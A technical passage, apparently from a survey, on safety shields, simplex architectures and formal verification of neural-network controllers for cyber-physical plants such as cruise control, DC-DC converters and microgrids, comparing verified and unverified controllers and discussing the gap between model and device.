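In their 2023 method, Brorholt and colleagues use simulation instead. They place n evenly spaced points along each side of a cell, which gives n³ points for three state variables. From each point, they simulate each action for one control period and record the cell where the simulation ends. The cruise game has 1.5 million cells, 64 points per cell and three actions, so this takes about 290 million simulations, before counting the front car's choices. Where the plant behaves randomly, they sample the random quantity as if it were another dimension or use its worst value.

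Simulations can miss transitions. Suppose we sample the reactor only at the midpoint of each cell. With the cooler on, the midpoint of cell 3 moves from 2.5 to 2.75, so the table lists cell 3 as the only successor and omits cell 4. The procedure then keeps cell 3 as safe. But a reactor that starts at 2.5 with the cooler always on passes through 2.75, 3.13 and 3.69 and reaches 4.53, which is unsafe. Sampling both ends of each cell would find every transition in this example, but a plant that bounces or switches can need more samples.

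Brorholt and colleagues state that this method cannot give hard guarantees, but say it works in practice because more samples can make the table as accurate as desired and the caution built into the cells often makes up for small errors. They tested the table for the bouncing ball on 100 million random states. With three points per dimension, it contained the transition from the state in more than 99 percent of cases. That rate alone is weak evidence of safety, because a two-minute game has 1,200 decisions and could include up to a dozen missing transitions. Most of these, however, lead to cells that are safe anyway.

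Sampling was about 130 times as fast as the reachability tool JuliaReach at computing a shield for the ball. On a grid of 3.6 million cells, sampling with four points per dimension took 19 minutes, while JuliaReach took 41 hours. Each JuliaReach computation took only about 20 milliseconds, but it had to run about seven million of them, one for each cell and action. The two shields are largely the same, though JuliaReach's is slightly more conservative. With a coarser time step, JuliaReach finished in 24.5 hours but could not show that the starting state was safe.

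The ball is a favourable case for JuliaReach because its motion between bounces is linear. Still, some engineers would accept a 41-hour computation, since they run it once per design and get a sound shield. For a plant with nonlinear equations or one more state variable, the sound computation could easily take months.

Brorholt and colleagues synthesised shields for their other plants only by sampling. With the finest grid for each plant, the times in minutes were:

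| Plant | Cells | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise game | 1.5 million | 13 | 23 | 36 |
| Boost converter | 7.0 million | 16 | 38 | 79 |
| Oil pump | 1.1 million | 32 | 97 | 323 |

The oil pump takes the longest even though it has the fewest cells, because it has the most dimensions and the number of points per cell grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### The converter's coarse grid

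On a coarse grid of 310,000 cells for the DC-DC converter, the method found a shield in 41 seconds with two samples per dimension, but with three or four it classified even the starting state as unsafe.

Extra samples can only add transitions to the table, which gives the opponent more choices, so the safe set can shrink but never grow. With three samples, the safe set no longer contained the starting state. The complete table has at least as many transitions, so it would exclude that state too, and no sound shield exists for this starting state on this grid. The shield from two samples exists only because its table is incomplete. In at least one of the cells it treats as safe, every action can lead to a cell it treats as unsafe.

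Brorholt and colleagues nevertheless found no violation when they tested this shield, probably because the cells are conservative. In the game, the opponent can exploit a missing transition at once by jumping to the worst point of the next cell, but the real circuit may never pass through that point. The shield may well be safe, but the test is now the only support for that, because the game that was supposed to justify the shield has no solution. On grids of 1.7 and 7 million cells, two, three and four samples all yield a shield, which is much better evidence.

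If an engineer raises the number of samples and then sees "no shield exists", they should refine the grid, because going back to fewer samples would only hide the problem.

### What a million clean runs establish

To test a shield, Brorholt and colleagues simulated a million runs in which it filtered the actions of an agent that picks them at random. They chose a random agent because a trained one may have learned to act safely and would seldom choose an action the shield had to block. No safety violations occurred with the shields for the cruise game, the converter and the oil pump.

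If each run fails with probability p, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^N. A 99 percent interval leaves 1 percent for error, half of it at each end, so its limit is the value of p at which this chance is 0.5 percent:

(1 − p)^N = 0.005, which gives p ≈ 5.3/N.

After a million safe runs, p is at most about 0.0000053, so the probability of a safe run is at least 99.9995 percent. Brorholt and colleagues report this figure for the three plants. For the ball they report 99.9999 percent, which would require about five million safe runs.

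The same 99.9995 percent probability of a safe run allows more frequent violations when runs are shorter. A ball game lasts 120 seconds, so a million games cover 3.8 years of play. At the limit of the interval, a violation would occur about once every 262 days. For the converter, Brorholt and colleagues count costs over runs of 120 microseconds. If the safety runs were equally long, a million of them would cover two minutes of operation and rule out, at 99 percent confidence, only a converter that fails more than once every 23 seconds. A converter that runs all day could then leave its voltage band 3,800 times and still be consistent with the test.

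These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. To rule out a rate above one violation per year at this confidence, one needs 5.3 years of simulated operation without a violation, whatever the length of each run. For the converter, that means 1.4 trillion runs. Short runs can also miss failures that build up slowly, such as a current that drifts toward its limit over several milliseconds.

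The interval holds only for the agent that accelerates and brakes at random, and a trained policy needs its own test. The best policy in the cruise game drives at the edge of the safe region, so it may spend most of its time in the cells where a missing transition would do harm. The random agent passes through those cells only occasionally.

Engineers also have to test a shield on runs they did not use to design it. If they try several grids and keep the one that passes, the runs they used to choose it are no longer independent evidence. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) applies this separation in a method that enlarges a shield during learning. The method proposes a new safe set from one part of the data and adopts the set only if it passes a certification test on the other part.

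Other shields accept some risk by design. The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the risk of every action and blocks any action whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. In a test world with lava, agents trained with thresholds of 1 and 0.1 percent still had a few violations. Even when the threshold for each action is low, the risk can add up over a long run. If each of 1,000 decisions had an independent 0.1 percent risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation would be 63 percent. The toolkit can also set the threshold to zero and assume that the surroundings behave in the worst possible way, as the cell game does.

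### Uppaal Coshy and the size of a shield

The 2023 experiments needed hand-written sampling code for each plant. *Uppaal Coshy*, which Brorholt and colleagues presented in 2025, automates the method inside Uppaal, a tool for modelling and checking timed systems. The user draws the plant as an automaton, states the safety property and gives the bounds and number of cells for each variable. The tool returns a shield, and Uppaal can then train a policy with the shield in place. The time between decisions no longer has to be constant.

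Automation introduced new ways for the guarantee to fail. The tool cannot recognise every source of randomness in a model, so it draws random values and repeats each simulation m times. It can therefore miss a rare outcome, such as an unusually weak bounce, even with many starting points.

The user can also leave variables out of the grid to reduce the number of cells, and the tool then fixes them at their initial values. This is harmless for a variable that only counts costs, but if the variable affects how the system behaves, as the converter's load does, the shield would be valid only for that initial value.

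The grid is finite, and the user decides how the tool treats states outside it. By default, the tool stops with an error if a simulation leaves the grid. If the user declares the outside safe, the shield may steer the plant there, where it is no longer protected. If the user declares it unsafe, the shield becomes stricter and, in the ball example, blocks high-speed hits that would send the ball out of range.

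A shield with a million cells is also awkward to store on a cheap chip. With two actions, each cell needs two bits, so the ball's 1.43 million cells take about 360 kilobytes. Neighbouring cells usually allow the same actions, so an algorithm called CAAP merges them into larger boxes. It starts from one cell and extends the box one direction at a time, as long as all cells in the box allow the same actions, the box does not overlap a finished one, and it does not cut a remaining region into two pieces. When the box cannot grow any further, CAAP starts the next. It stores the result as a decision tree, a series of questions such as "is x below 1?". The reactor's five cells become three regions: below 1 everything is allowed, from 1 to 2 the cooler must be on, and above 2 no action is safe.

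Brorholt and colleagues measured the following sizes and times:

| Model | Cells | Regions after compression | Synthesis | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 s | 53 s |
| Boost converter | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 s | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

In the random walk, a player has to cover a distance within a time limit, using steps that are either slow with a small penalty or fast with a large one. The tool takes longest on the converter, even though the converter has far fewer cells than the ball, because the converter's outcomes vary so much that the tool repeats every simulation 20 times.

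The compressed shield allows exactly the same actions as the original, so it is equally safe and no more restrictive. With 571 regions, a well-balanced tree needs about ten comparisons per decision, which even a simple microcontroller can do well within a tenth of a millisecond.

A better choice of variables can save even more. Between bounces and hits, the ball's mechanical energy stays constant while its height changes. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by energy and speed instead of height and speed, 1,300 cells were enough. Synthesis took 5 seconds, and compression left 79 regions. Finding such a change of variables requires knowing the physics.

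The statistical evidence for these shields is thinner than in 2023. Each passed 10,000 runs without a violation, which by the same formula limits the probability of an unsafe run to 0.053 percent. (The caption in the paper gives "at least 99.47%" safe, probably a misprint for 99.947.)

### Handing control to a proven backup

Grids become too large for plants with many state variables. The cruise game has three, and a grid of the same resolution for the six variables of the ARCH-COMP cars would need about two trillion cells. The simplex architecture needs no grid because it relies on a second controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without any guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of the two controls the plant. Engineers first used the architecture to try out new controllers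 on running systems.

A grid shield blocks individual actions and lets the policy choose among the rest. The simplex monitor instead hands control to a backup controller and returns it to the policy later. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the backup need not match the abilities of the controller it replaces. For example, a car's backup may do nothing except stop the car.

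The main difficulty is the switching rule, which engineers have to design for each system. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the plant safe, but if it switches much earlier, the learned controller is rarely in control. One option is to compute the reachable states during operation, but this has to finish within the time left in each control period. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that needs less computation.

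They start from a barrier certificate for the backup, written as a safety margin h that is negative in unsafe states. As long as h is positive, the backup can keep the plant safe forever. The monitor only has to check that the network's next command will not use up the margin. It predicts h at the end of the control period η from its rates of change under that command, and hands over to the backup if

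h + ηh′ + (η²/2)h″ + … − λ ≤ 0.

Here λ is the largest error that cutting off the series can cause. This bound holds only within a given operating range, so the monitor also switches if the state could leave that range within one period.

For the car that approaches a stationary obstacle, h is again d − v²/(2b), the distance left over after braking. With b = 4 m/s², a speed of 10 m/s and a distance of 14 metres, h is 1.5 metres. If the network outputs a command to coast for 0.1 seconds, h falls by 1 metre and stays positive, so the shield allows it. If the network outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s² for the same time, h′ is −15 and h″ is −3, so the predicted h is 1.5 − 1.5 − 0.015 = −0.015, and the backup brakes instead. The series ends after the second-derivative term, so λ is zero.

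### The microgrid study

A microgrid is a small power network with its own sources, such as solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator, that can run with or without the public grid. Damare and colleagues trained a neural network with four layers of 128 neurons to control the voltage of the solar panels' inverter. The voltage must stay within 3 percent of 480 volts. The backup is a droop controller, a standard device that adjusts the voltage in proportion to the power it delivers. Its barrier certificate is a polynomial with 41 to 92 terms, depending on how many sources are connected. A new decision is due every 3.2 milliseconds.

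To check whether the rule switches too early, one test replaced the network with a dummy controller that raises the voltage until it exceeds the limit. Over 100 runs, the monitor took over at 492.1 volts on average, about three control periods before the violation would have occurred. The learned controller can therefore use nearly the whole permitted voltage range.

The trained network brought the voltage close to its target in 68 to 81 milliseconds, depending on the configuration, compared with 102 to 116 for the droop controller. In 300 runs from random states, the monitor never had to intervene.

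The results differed when Damare and colleagues searched for bad states. They took 100,000 states per configuration and shifted each one slightly in the direction that made the network's decision worse. Across the three configurations, they found 8, 6 and 5 states from which the network alone violated the voltage limit. With the monitor in place, the voltage stayed within limits in all 19 cases, and the network regained control after an average of 7 to 19 control periods, depending on how cautiously the monitor returned control. Ordinary testing would probably not have found these states, but the simplex architecture handles them without anyone having to identify them first.

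The network can also learn from its mistakes during operation. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) lists Neural Simplex among the variants of the architecture, which lets the safe controller pass information to the complex one to avoid needless interventions. Damare and colleagues used Neural Simplex to retrain the network while the backup controller was running. When the monitor waited a little longer before returning control, the retrained network no longer failed from any of the 19 states. The guarantee still holds after retraining because it does not depend on the network's weights.

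The network ran on a computer off campus, so its commands took 4.34 milliseconds and arrived one control period late. The monitor ran separately, inside the power-system simulator, so it could still compare each late command with the current state before passing it on.

According to the theorem behind the rule, the plant stays safe forever if it starts in a state from which the backup can recover. The printed proof has a gap because it treats the predicted margin at the end of the period as a lower limit for the whole period, but the margin could drop below zero and recover before the end. Checking the lowest value of the predicted curve during the period would fix this with little extra computation. The error bound λ may also be too small, because Damare and colleagues computed it with a numerical solver that can stop at a local maximum.

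The guarantee also fails if the plant does not follow the equations used in the certificate. Damare and colleagues assume dynamics without noise and do not model the battery's switch between charging and discharging, so their tests keep the battery in one mode. They planned to extend the method to noisy and hybrid systems. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) cites a later barrier-based simplex architecture for approximate and hybrid dynamics. A boost converter would need the extension to hybrid dynamics, since its equations change whenever its switch opens or closes.

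## How verified controllers compare with unverified ones

A cruise controller that stays 200 metres behind the car in front is safe but not useful. To choose between a verified controller and an unverified one, engineers need to know how much performance they would give up for the guarantee and how often the unverified controller fails.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison tests every controller on the same plant, with the same disturbances, cost function and amount of training, because a difference in any of these can decide the outcome. Starting states can also change the result. Prebet and colleagues' second highway network completed 1,000 test runs without a crash, but it crashed thousands of times when they started it in more dangerous states.

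A comparison of verified and unverified controllers should report violations, control performance, the share of starting states covered and verification time together, because improving one can easily worsen another. A policy can improve its performance by taking risks, and a proof may succeed only because the engineer shrank the set of starting states.

The controllers also differ in what makes them safe. A *proved* network has fixed weights that a verifier has checked, and it runs without a runtime safeguard. A *shielded* network can output any action, but the shield lets only safe ones reach the plant. A *penalised* network was trained with a penalty for violations, but nothing prevents them after training. All three may pass the same test, but the test is the only evidence that the penalised network is safe.

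### What penalties achieve

Brorholt and colleagues compared penalised and shielded policies on the cruise game, the boost converter, the oil pump and two simpler problems. They trained ordinary policies with a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each violation. They also tested such policies with a shield added after training (post-shielding) and policies trained behind the shield from the start (pre-shielding). They repeated each training and evaluation ten times, with 1,000 runs per evaluation, and reported the averages.

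The pattern was similar on all plants. Policies without a shield had the lowest cost when the penalty was small, but they violated the safety property. Larger penalties reduced the violations without ruling them out.

The low cost of the unshielded policies makes safety seem to raise costs more than it does, because the evaluated cost leaves out the penalty for violations used in training. On some of these plants, a policy achieves the lowest cost by violating the safety requirement. The oil pump's cost is the accumulated volume of oil in the tank, so an empty tank adds nothing to it. In the bouncing-ball game, the lowest-cost policy without a penalty is never to hit the ball, and even a penalty of 10 is less than the cost of the roughly 48 hits that keep it in play. The converter's cost is the accumulated voltage error plus the number of switches, so a policy can switch less often by letting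 the voltage drift out of its band.

Comparing policies that do not violate the property is therefore more informative, but a test of 1,000 runs can't reliably identify them. A policy that passes all 1,000 may still fail in up to 0.5 percent of runs, at 99 percent confidence, by the formula used for the shields. The shields for these three plants passed a million runs.

### Adding the shield before or after training

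Pre-shielded policies outperformed post-shielded ones. For the cruise game, where the car should follow as closely as possible, Brorholt and colleagues report these results:

| Controller | Cost | Interventions by the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Post-shielded, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Post-shielded, fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Post-shielded, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
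| Post-shielded, policy's preferred safe action | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Pre-shielded | 6,912 | not applicable |

When a post-shield blocks an action, several safe actions may remain. The baseline picks one at random, and the other post-shielded versions choose by a rule. For the version that picks the policy's preferred action, the paper lists the change in cost as −1.1 percent, but the cost rises by 1.1 percent, from 11,371 to 11,493.

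None of the rules makes much difference. The pre-shielded policy's cost is 39 percent lower than the baseline's. The best post-shielded policy's cost is 56 percent higher than the pre-shielded policy's, even after 4,000 extra training runs to optimise its choices.

The navigation benchmark, where a square obstacle from (1, 1) to (2, 2) blocks the robot's direct route from (3, 3) to the origin, shows why. Suppose the robot can turn on the spot and its cost is the distance it travels to the origin. Without a shield or a penalty, it learns to drive straight to the origin through the obstacle, a distance of 4.24. If we then add a shield, the robot drives to the corner at (2, 2), where the shield stops it, and has to follow the edge to (1, 2) before it can turn toward the origin, for a total of 4.65. A robot trained with the shield heads for (1, 2) from the start and travels 4.47. Avoiding the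 obstacle therefore adds 0.23 to the distance, and adding the shield only after training adds another 0.18.

In the cruise game, similarly, a policy that has learned to drive too close can repeatedly trigger the shield, which makes it brake, and then have to close the gap again. A pre-shielded policy can learn to settle at a distance where the shield rarely restricts it.

The post-shielded policy in the table was trained with a penalty of only 10. If the penalty had been larger, the shield might have overridden the policy less often, so the 39 percent is specific to this setting. But Brorholt and colleagues found that pre-shielding was better on the other plants too.

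The table also shows that, in the cruise game, the version with the fewest interventions had the highest cost and the version with the most had the lowest. This casts doubt on minimum interference as a design goal. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most post-shields follow this principle, doing nothing until the policy is about to take an unsafe action. An early correction may avoid a later one that adds more cost.

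Pre-shielding isn't always possible, because the network may already be trained or the training algorithm may be unable to handle a list of forbidden actions. For such algorithms, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* offers a second kind of shield, which replaces the policy's choice if it is unsafe. The toolkit's term for this is post-shielding, even when it happens during training. It works with any algorithm but can distort what the policy learns. Suppose the policy chooses to accelerate, the shield brakes instead, and the car goes on to earn a good reward. If the algorithm records the original choice, it credits the reward to accelerating. The policy may then keep choosing unsafe actions that the shield has to correct.

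*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes three ways to prevent unsafe actions. Masking removes them before the algorithm chooses. Replacement substitutes a safe action for an unsafe choice, while projection moves the choice to the nearest safe action, which suits continuous commands such as an acceleration. The paper also advises on which action the algorithm should record after a correction.

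### Training a network that is easy to verify

A shield leaves the network unchanged, but engineers can also train the network so that a verifier can prove it safe without one. The navigation benchmark in the 2026 ARCH-COMP suite tests how much this helps by comparing two networks of the same size on the same task. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning. The other was trained on sets of states, so each training step used a state together with the states around it and updated the weights for the entire set.

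Sasaki and colleagues report the following times in seconds, with the number of pieces into which the tools split the starting set where they give it:

| Tool | Standard network | Set-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 | 2.3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 (640 pieces) | 22 (25 pieces) |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 |
| immrax | no result | 33 (225 pieces) |

CORA is 181 times faster on the set-trained network, and CROWN-Reach is 6 times faster. In discrete-time tests by Akinwande and colleagues, CORA was also 36 times faster on this network, and CLIPPER was 8 times faster.

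Training on sets helps because a verifier also works with sets. If nearby states produce similar commands, the set of possible commands stays small, and so does the enclosure of the next states. Because errors compound in the loop, a small improvement at each decision becomes a large one after the navigation task's 30 decisions.

Sasaki and colleagues describe the method as adversarial training, but that term usually means training on the single worst input an attack can find near each state. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared the two approaches. Networks trained on adversarial inputs improved only against the attack used in training, whereas networks trained on sets could be formally verified for large disturbances.

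The navigation pair is a limited comparison because it has only one network of each kind, and Tian and colleagues found that verification results can vary greatly between networks that differ only in their weights. The benchmark also doesn't measure performance beyond reaching the goal and avoiding the obstacle, so readers can't tell from the verification times whether the set-trained network uses more energy or takes a longer route.

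The double pendulum benchmark has a "less robust" and a "more robust" controller, and it tests them on different requirements. The more robust one fails, but this isn't evidence against robust training, because its requirement is tighter. Suppose an arm of the pendulum starts at an angle of 1.3 radians and moves outward at 1.3 radians per second. The more robust controller has to keep the angle below 1.5, which means decelerating the arm at about 4.2 radians per second squared. The less robust one only has to keep it below 2, for which about 1.2 is enough. The control periods also differ (0.02 and 0.05 seconds), as do the horizons (0.4 seconds and 1 second). A fair comparison would test both controllers on both requirements, with the same control period.

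### Putting the verifier into the training loop

The training algorithm can also use the verifier directly. In *Verification in the Loop* (2021), a verifier computes the current controller's reachable set during training. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) develops this approach further and compares the result with six other safe reinforcement learning methods, including two versions of PPO that adjust their penalty weight during training and a method based on barrier functions.

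The training starts with a short horizon and lengthens it gradually. At each stage, α,β-CROWN bounds the states the loop can reach, and the policy loses reward if these bounds extend into the unsafe region. The algorithm also stores starting states that led to a violation or a near miss, so that later training does not undo earlier progress. If some starting states remain unproved at the end, the algorithm groups them by the kind of violation and fine-tunes a separate copy of the network for each group. During operation, the starting state determines which copy controls the plant.

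Wu and colleagues tested the method on a car that follows a lane, a vehicle that avoids five moving obstacles, and three drone tasks. They simulated ten million starting states per task, with episodes of 500 steps. Their own controllers had no violations. The table gives the best result among the six other methods in each column, so the figures in a row may come from different methods:

| Task | Steps verified from every start | Best other method | Safe for the whole episode, best other method | Reward | Best other method |
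|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 99.9% | 214 | 383 |
| Vehicle avoidance | 50 | 13 | 94.2% | 401 | 393 |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 99.9% | 401 | 411 |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 99.7% | 364 | 374 |
| 3D drone | 15 | 4 | 88.3% | 122 | 145 |

The verified horizons make the other methods look worse than they are, because a horizon counts only if the verifier can prove safety from every starting state. In lane following, the verifier could prove 80 safe steps from 88.5 to 99.8 percent of the starting regions, depending on the method. The method that reached 99.8 percent, RESPO, also earned the highest reward, 383. Going from 99.8 to 100 percent therefore came with a 44 percent lower reward. (This percentage depends on where the reward scale has its zero, so it is only a rough measure of performance.)

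On the drones, Wu and colleagues' controllers were easier to verify than those from the other methods. For most of the other methods, the verifier could not prove the required number of steps from any starting region. This is unsurprising, because Wu and colleagues trained their controllers on the verifier's own bounds and the other controllers had no such training.

The simulated violations are a fairer test because they do not depend on the verifier. On the 3D drone, even the safest of the other methods failed from almost 12 percent of starting states. On the 2D drone with fixed obstacles, the method with the highest reward, 411, failed from about 2.5 percent of starting states. RESPO was nearly free of violations there, which made it about as safe as the verified controller, but its reward was only 339, compared with 401 for the verified controller.

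Wu and colleagues conclude that only lane following has a significant loss of reward, but the 3D drone task probably does too. Its rewards are 122 and 145, with standard deviations of 14 and 12 over ten episodes, so the gap is about four times its standard error. The small advantage in vehicle avoidance could easily be due to chance.

The proofs also cover only the first 15 to 80 steps of each episode. The evidence for the remaining steps comes from simulations, although ten million runs without a violation are strong evidence for the simulated plant. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an invariant would give a clearly stronger guarantee.

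### Comparison with a classical controller

All of these experiments compare learned controllers with each other. *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, from around 2020, compares learned and conventional control for a simple cruise controller. The front car's speed varies at random between 36 and 44 m/s. The following car must stay 120 to 180 metres behind it and keep its own speed between 25 and 55 m/s.

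The classical controller is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which applies a fixed linear rule that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands. The other is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers computed an invariant for each controller, then trained a third policy to switch between the two to save energy. A guard rule prevents this policy from choosing a controller when the system's state is outside that controller's invariant.

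They ran each option from the same 500 starting states for 100 steps:

| Controller | Safe runs | Energy cost |
|---|---|---|
| LQR only | 97.4% | 854.8 |
| Neural network only | 99.0% | 997.5 |
| Random switching | 99.6% | 1,085.5 |
| Learned switching with guard | 100% | 835.7 |

The neural network used 17 percent more energy than the LQR. It failed in 5 runs and the LQR failed in 13, but this difference is too small to show that the network is safer. The LQR's failures do show that a classical controller is not automatically safe. Its linear rule does not account for the limits on distance and speed.

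Learned switching was the safest option and used slightly less energy than the LQR, but the test favoured it. Every starting state lay in at least one controller's invariant, so the guard could always select a safe controller, whereas each controller alone was also tested from states outside its invariant.

When the researchers made the front car's speed vary four times as much as planned, the guarantee no longer applied. The switching controller was still safe in 99.6 percent of runs, compared with 94.6 percent for the LQR and 97.4 percent for the network. They also tested two neural networks on the Van der Pol oscillator under the planned disturbance. Used alone, the networks were safe in 86.4 and 95.6 percent of runs. Guarded switching was safe in 100 percent and again used the least energy.

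The microgrid study by Damare and colleagues is more favourable to learned controllers. Their network, with a monitor and a classical backup, settled the voltage in about a third less time than the classical controller alone. In both studies a classical controller also helps keep the system safe, so the choice isn't simply between a learned controller and a classical one.

### When safety lowers performance and when it helps learning

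A safety restriction can never improve the best result that a policy could reach with unlimited training, because every safe policy is also available without the restriction. Some unsafe policy may score higher. In the navigation example, the route through the obstacle is shorter than any safe route. This may also explain the lane-following result and the low costs of the unshielded policies in the Aalborg experiments.

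In practice, however, training is limited, and a restriction also leaves the policy fewer options to explore. In the ball game, Brorholt and colleagues found that the pre-shielded policy was much simpler than the post-shielded one and training converged faster, because the learner never had to work out what to do in unsafe states.

The benefit should be greatest when data are scarce. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't test actions itself. The methods it studies start from an existing policy and fall back on it where there are too few recordings to justify a change. A shield restricts both the new policy and the fallback to actions it classifies as safe.

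With small datasets, the shielded methods consistently outperformed the unshielded ones. The shield helped most in the worst cases. For every dataset size, the average over the worst 1 percent of shielded results was better than the overall average without a shield. In this scoring, a negative score means that the policy has some chance of reaching an unsafe state. The shielded methods' average score stayed above zero on three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, a set of randomly generated decision problems, it started slightly below zero, so even the shielded policies were not entirely safe with very little data.

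## From the verified model to the physical device

Most of the controllers compared so far ran in simulators that solve the same equations that the proof uses. On a real device, those equations are only approximately right, commands arrive late, the chip rounds numbers, and sensor readings contain errors. Any of these can make a controller unsafe on the device, even if the proof about its model is correct.

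### Air drag and the 2020 cruise controller

Tran, Yang and colleagues (*NNV*, 2020) trained a cruise controller on a linear model of two cars that leaves out air drag. They checked it on that model and on a nonlinear one that adds the small drag term from the ARCH-COMP equations. They divided the lead car's starting speed into six ranges between 24 and 30 m/s. On the linear model, the controller was safe in the three fastest ranges and unsafe in the other three, but on the nonlinear model it was unsafe in all six.

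Tran and colleagues call this result surprising and attribute it to training on the linear model. Drag alone is too weak to explain it, since by the benchmark's equations it sets each car back by less than half a metre in five seconds. It also slows the follower slightly more than the lead car, so it would help to keep the distance if the commands stayed the same. Either the network responded to the slightly different readings with much worse commands, or something else differed between the two experiments.

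The cruise controller that all four tools verified in 2026 has the same size, five layers of 20 neurons, and the same plant equations, including drag. Neither publication says whether it is the same network. The test scenarios, however, are very different:

| | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting gap | 59–62 m | 79–100 m |
| Least spare distance at the start | 6.3 m | 26.7 m |
| Lead car's starting speed | 24–30 m/s | 32–32.2 m/s |
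| Follower's starting speed | 30–30.5 m/s | 30–30.2 m/s |
| Lead car's braking command | −5 m/s² | −2 m/s² |

A follower that holds its speed passes the 2026 test. In the 2020 test, if it holds 30.5 m/s behind a lead car that starts at 29 m/s, it breaks the distance rule after about 1.6 seconds and has almost hit the lead car after five. To pass, it would have to brake at about 3.2 m/s² from the start, or at 4.7 m/s² if the lead car starts at 24 m/s. The 2026 proof is therefore not evidence that anyone fixed the problem found in 2020.

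One remedy is to add a bounded disturbance to the plant equations. If the follower's true acceleration may differ from the model's by up to 0.2 m/s², roughly the effect of a 2 percent slope, a proof covers every car within that limit. However, the disturbance widens the reachable set. Over five seconds, an uncorrected error of this size can shorten the gap by 2.5 metres and add 1.4 metres to the required distance. Together, these would use up 3.9 of the 6.3 spare metres in the 2020 scenario, but only a small part of the 26.7 spare metres in the 2026 scenario. A more faithful model also takes more computing time. NNV took about 23 times as long for the nonlinear cars as for the linear ones.

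### Measuring how far the model is off

Engineers can choose the size of the disturbance by comparing the model with recordings from the device, which is called conformance testing. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) treats this as an optimisation problem. Each test case consists of a starting state, a sequence of inputs and the outputs measured at known times. The optimisation selects model parameters and disturbance sets to make the reachable sets as small as possible while still containing every measurement. The paper applies this to robots that touch objects, modelled as hybrid automata with linear dynamics in each mode, and also fits the uncertainty in the jumps between modes.

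The fitted sets cover only what happened in the tests. If nobody tested the car on a wet road, the disturbance bound may be too small for wet roads. A single bad measurement can also enlarge the sets and make the proof harder. Engineers need new recordings to estimate how often the bound fails, just as they need fresh runs to test a shield.

Beg, Abbas and colleagues made this comparison with a 200-watt prototype buck converter in *Model Validation of PWM DC–DC Converters* (2017). They checked their hybrid automata against measurements, using a conformance degree, and then used reachability analysis to verify that the converter is stable. They covered open-loop operation and hysteresis control, but no learned controller.

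A conformance degree usually consists of two numbers, a time tolerance τ and a value tolerance ε. Two runs conform if every point on one has a counterpart on the other that is at most τ away in time and ε away in value. The time tolerance is needed because of switching. If the real switch opens a tenth of a microsecond later than the modelled one, the voltage across it briefly differs by the full supply voltage, although the two runs are practically the same.

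The safety limits then have to be tightened by the value tolerance. If a boost converter's measured output may differ from the model's by 0.1 volts, proving that the real output stays between 14.5 and 15.5 volts requires showing that the modelled output stays between 14.6 and 15.4. With a load of 30 ohms and a capacitor of 20 microfarads, the output then falls through the permitted band in 32 microseconds instead of 40, so the controller, which was meant to avoid frequent switching, has to switch more often.

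### When the command takes effect

The single pendulum's controller passes under sample-and-hold but fails if the network reacts continuously, so the result can depend on timing alone. In the failing run that Sasaki and colleagues show, the pendulum starts at an angle of 1.175 radians, moving outward at 0.2 radians per second, and half a second later its angle is still above the permitted 1 radian.

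The controller with fresher information does worse here, possibly because a held command is based on an earlier reading, which has a larger angle when the pendulum is swinging back. If the network outputs stronger commands at larger angles, the held command is slightly too strong, which helps the pendulum arrive in time. In another loop, the same effect could cause an overshoot. A proof for one timing scheme therefore does not carry over to another, even one that looks better.

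Sample-and-hold is an idealisation too, because it assumes that the new command takes effect at the moment of the reading. Schwan and colleagues' converter network needed up to 27.5 microseconds to compute each command. With the switch closed, the output of the boost converter above falls by about 0.7 volts in that time, which is more than two thirds of its permitted band.

A model can include the delay by having the plant follow the previous command until the delay has passed, which requires an extra state variable to store that command. This adds fairly little computation if the delay is constant. If the delay can be anything from zero to 27.5 microseconds, the verifier has to cover every time at which the command could change, and the enclosure may become wider than the permitted band. Engineers can avoid this by making every command wait for the start of the next control period. The controller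 then always acts on information that is one period old, but the delay is known exactly.

*Modelling and Validation of Power Electronics Converter Systems using Coloured Petri Nets* (2022) includes such delays in a model of a buck converter and its controller, simulated in steps of 0.05 microseconds. However, the comparison with hardware used an open-loop configuration, so it provides little evidence of how the delays affect feedback.

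The switching period can also vary. In their ARCH benchmark, Beg and colleagues computed reachable sets for the forward converter with periods between 24.39 and 25.64 microseconds. In separate computations, they varied the input between 98 and 102 volts and the duty cycle between 0.39 and 0.41. Varying one quantity at a time keeps each enclosure small, but a real converter can have a low input voltage and a long period at the same time, and these computations do not cover that case.

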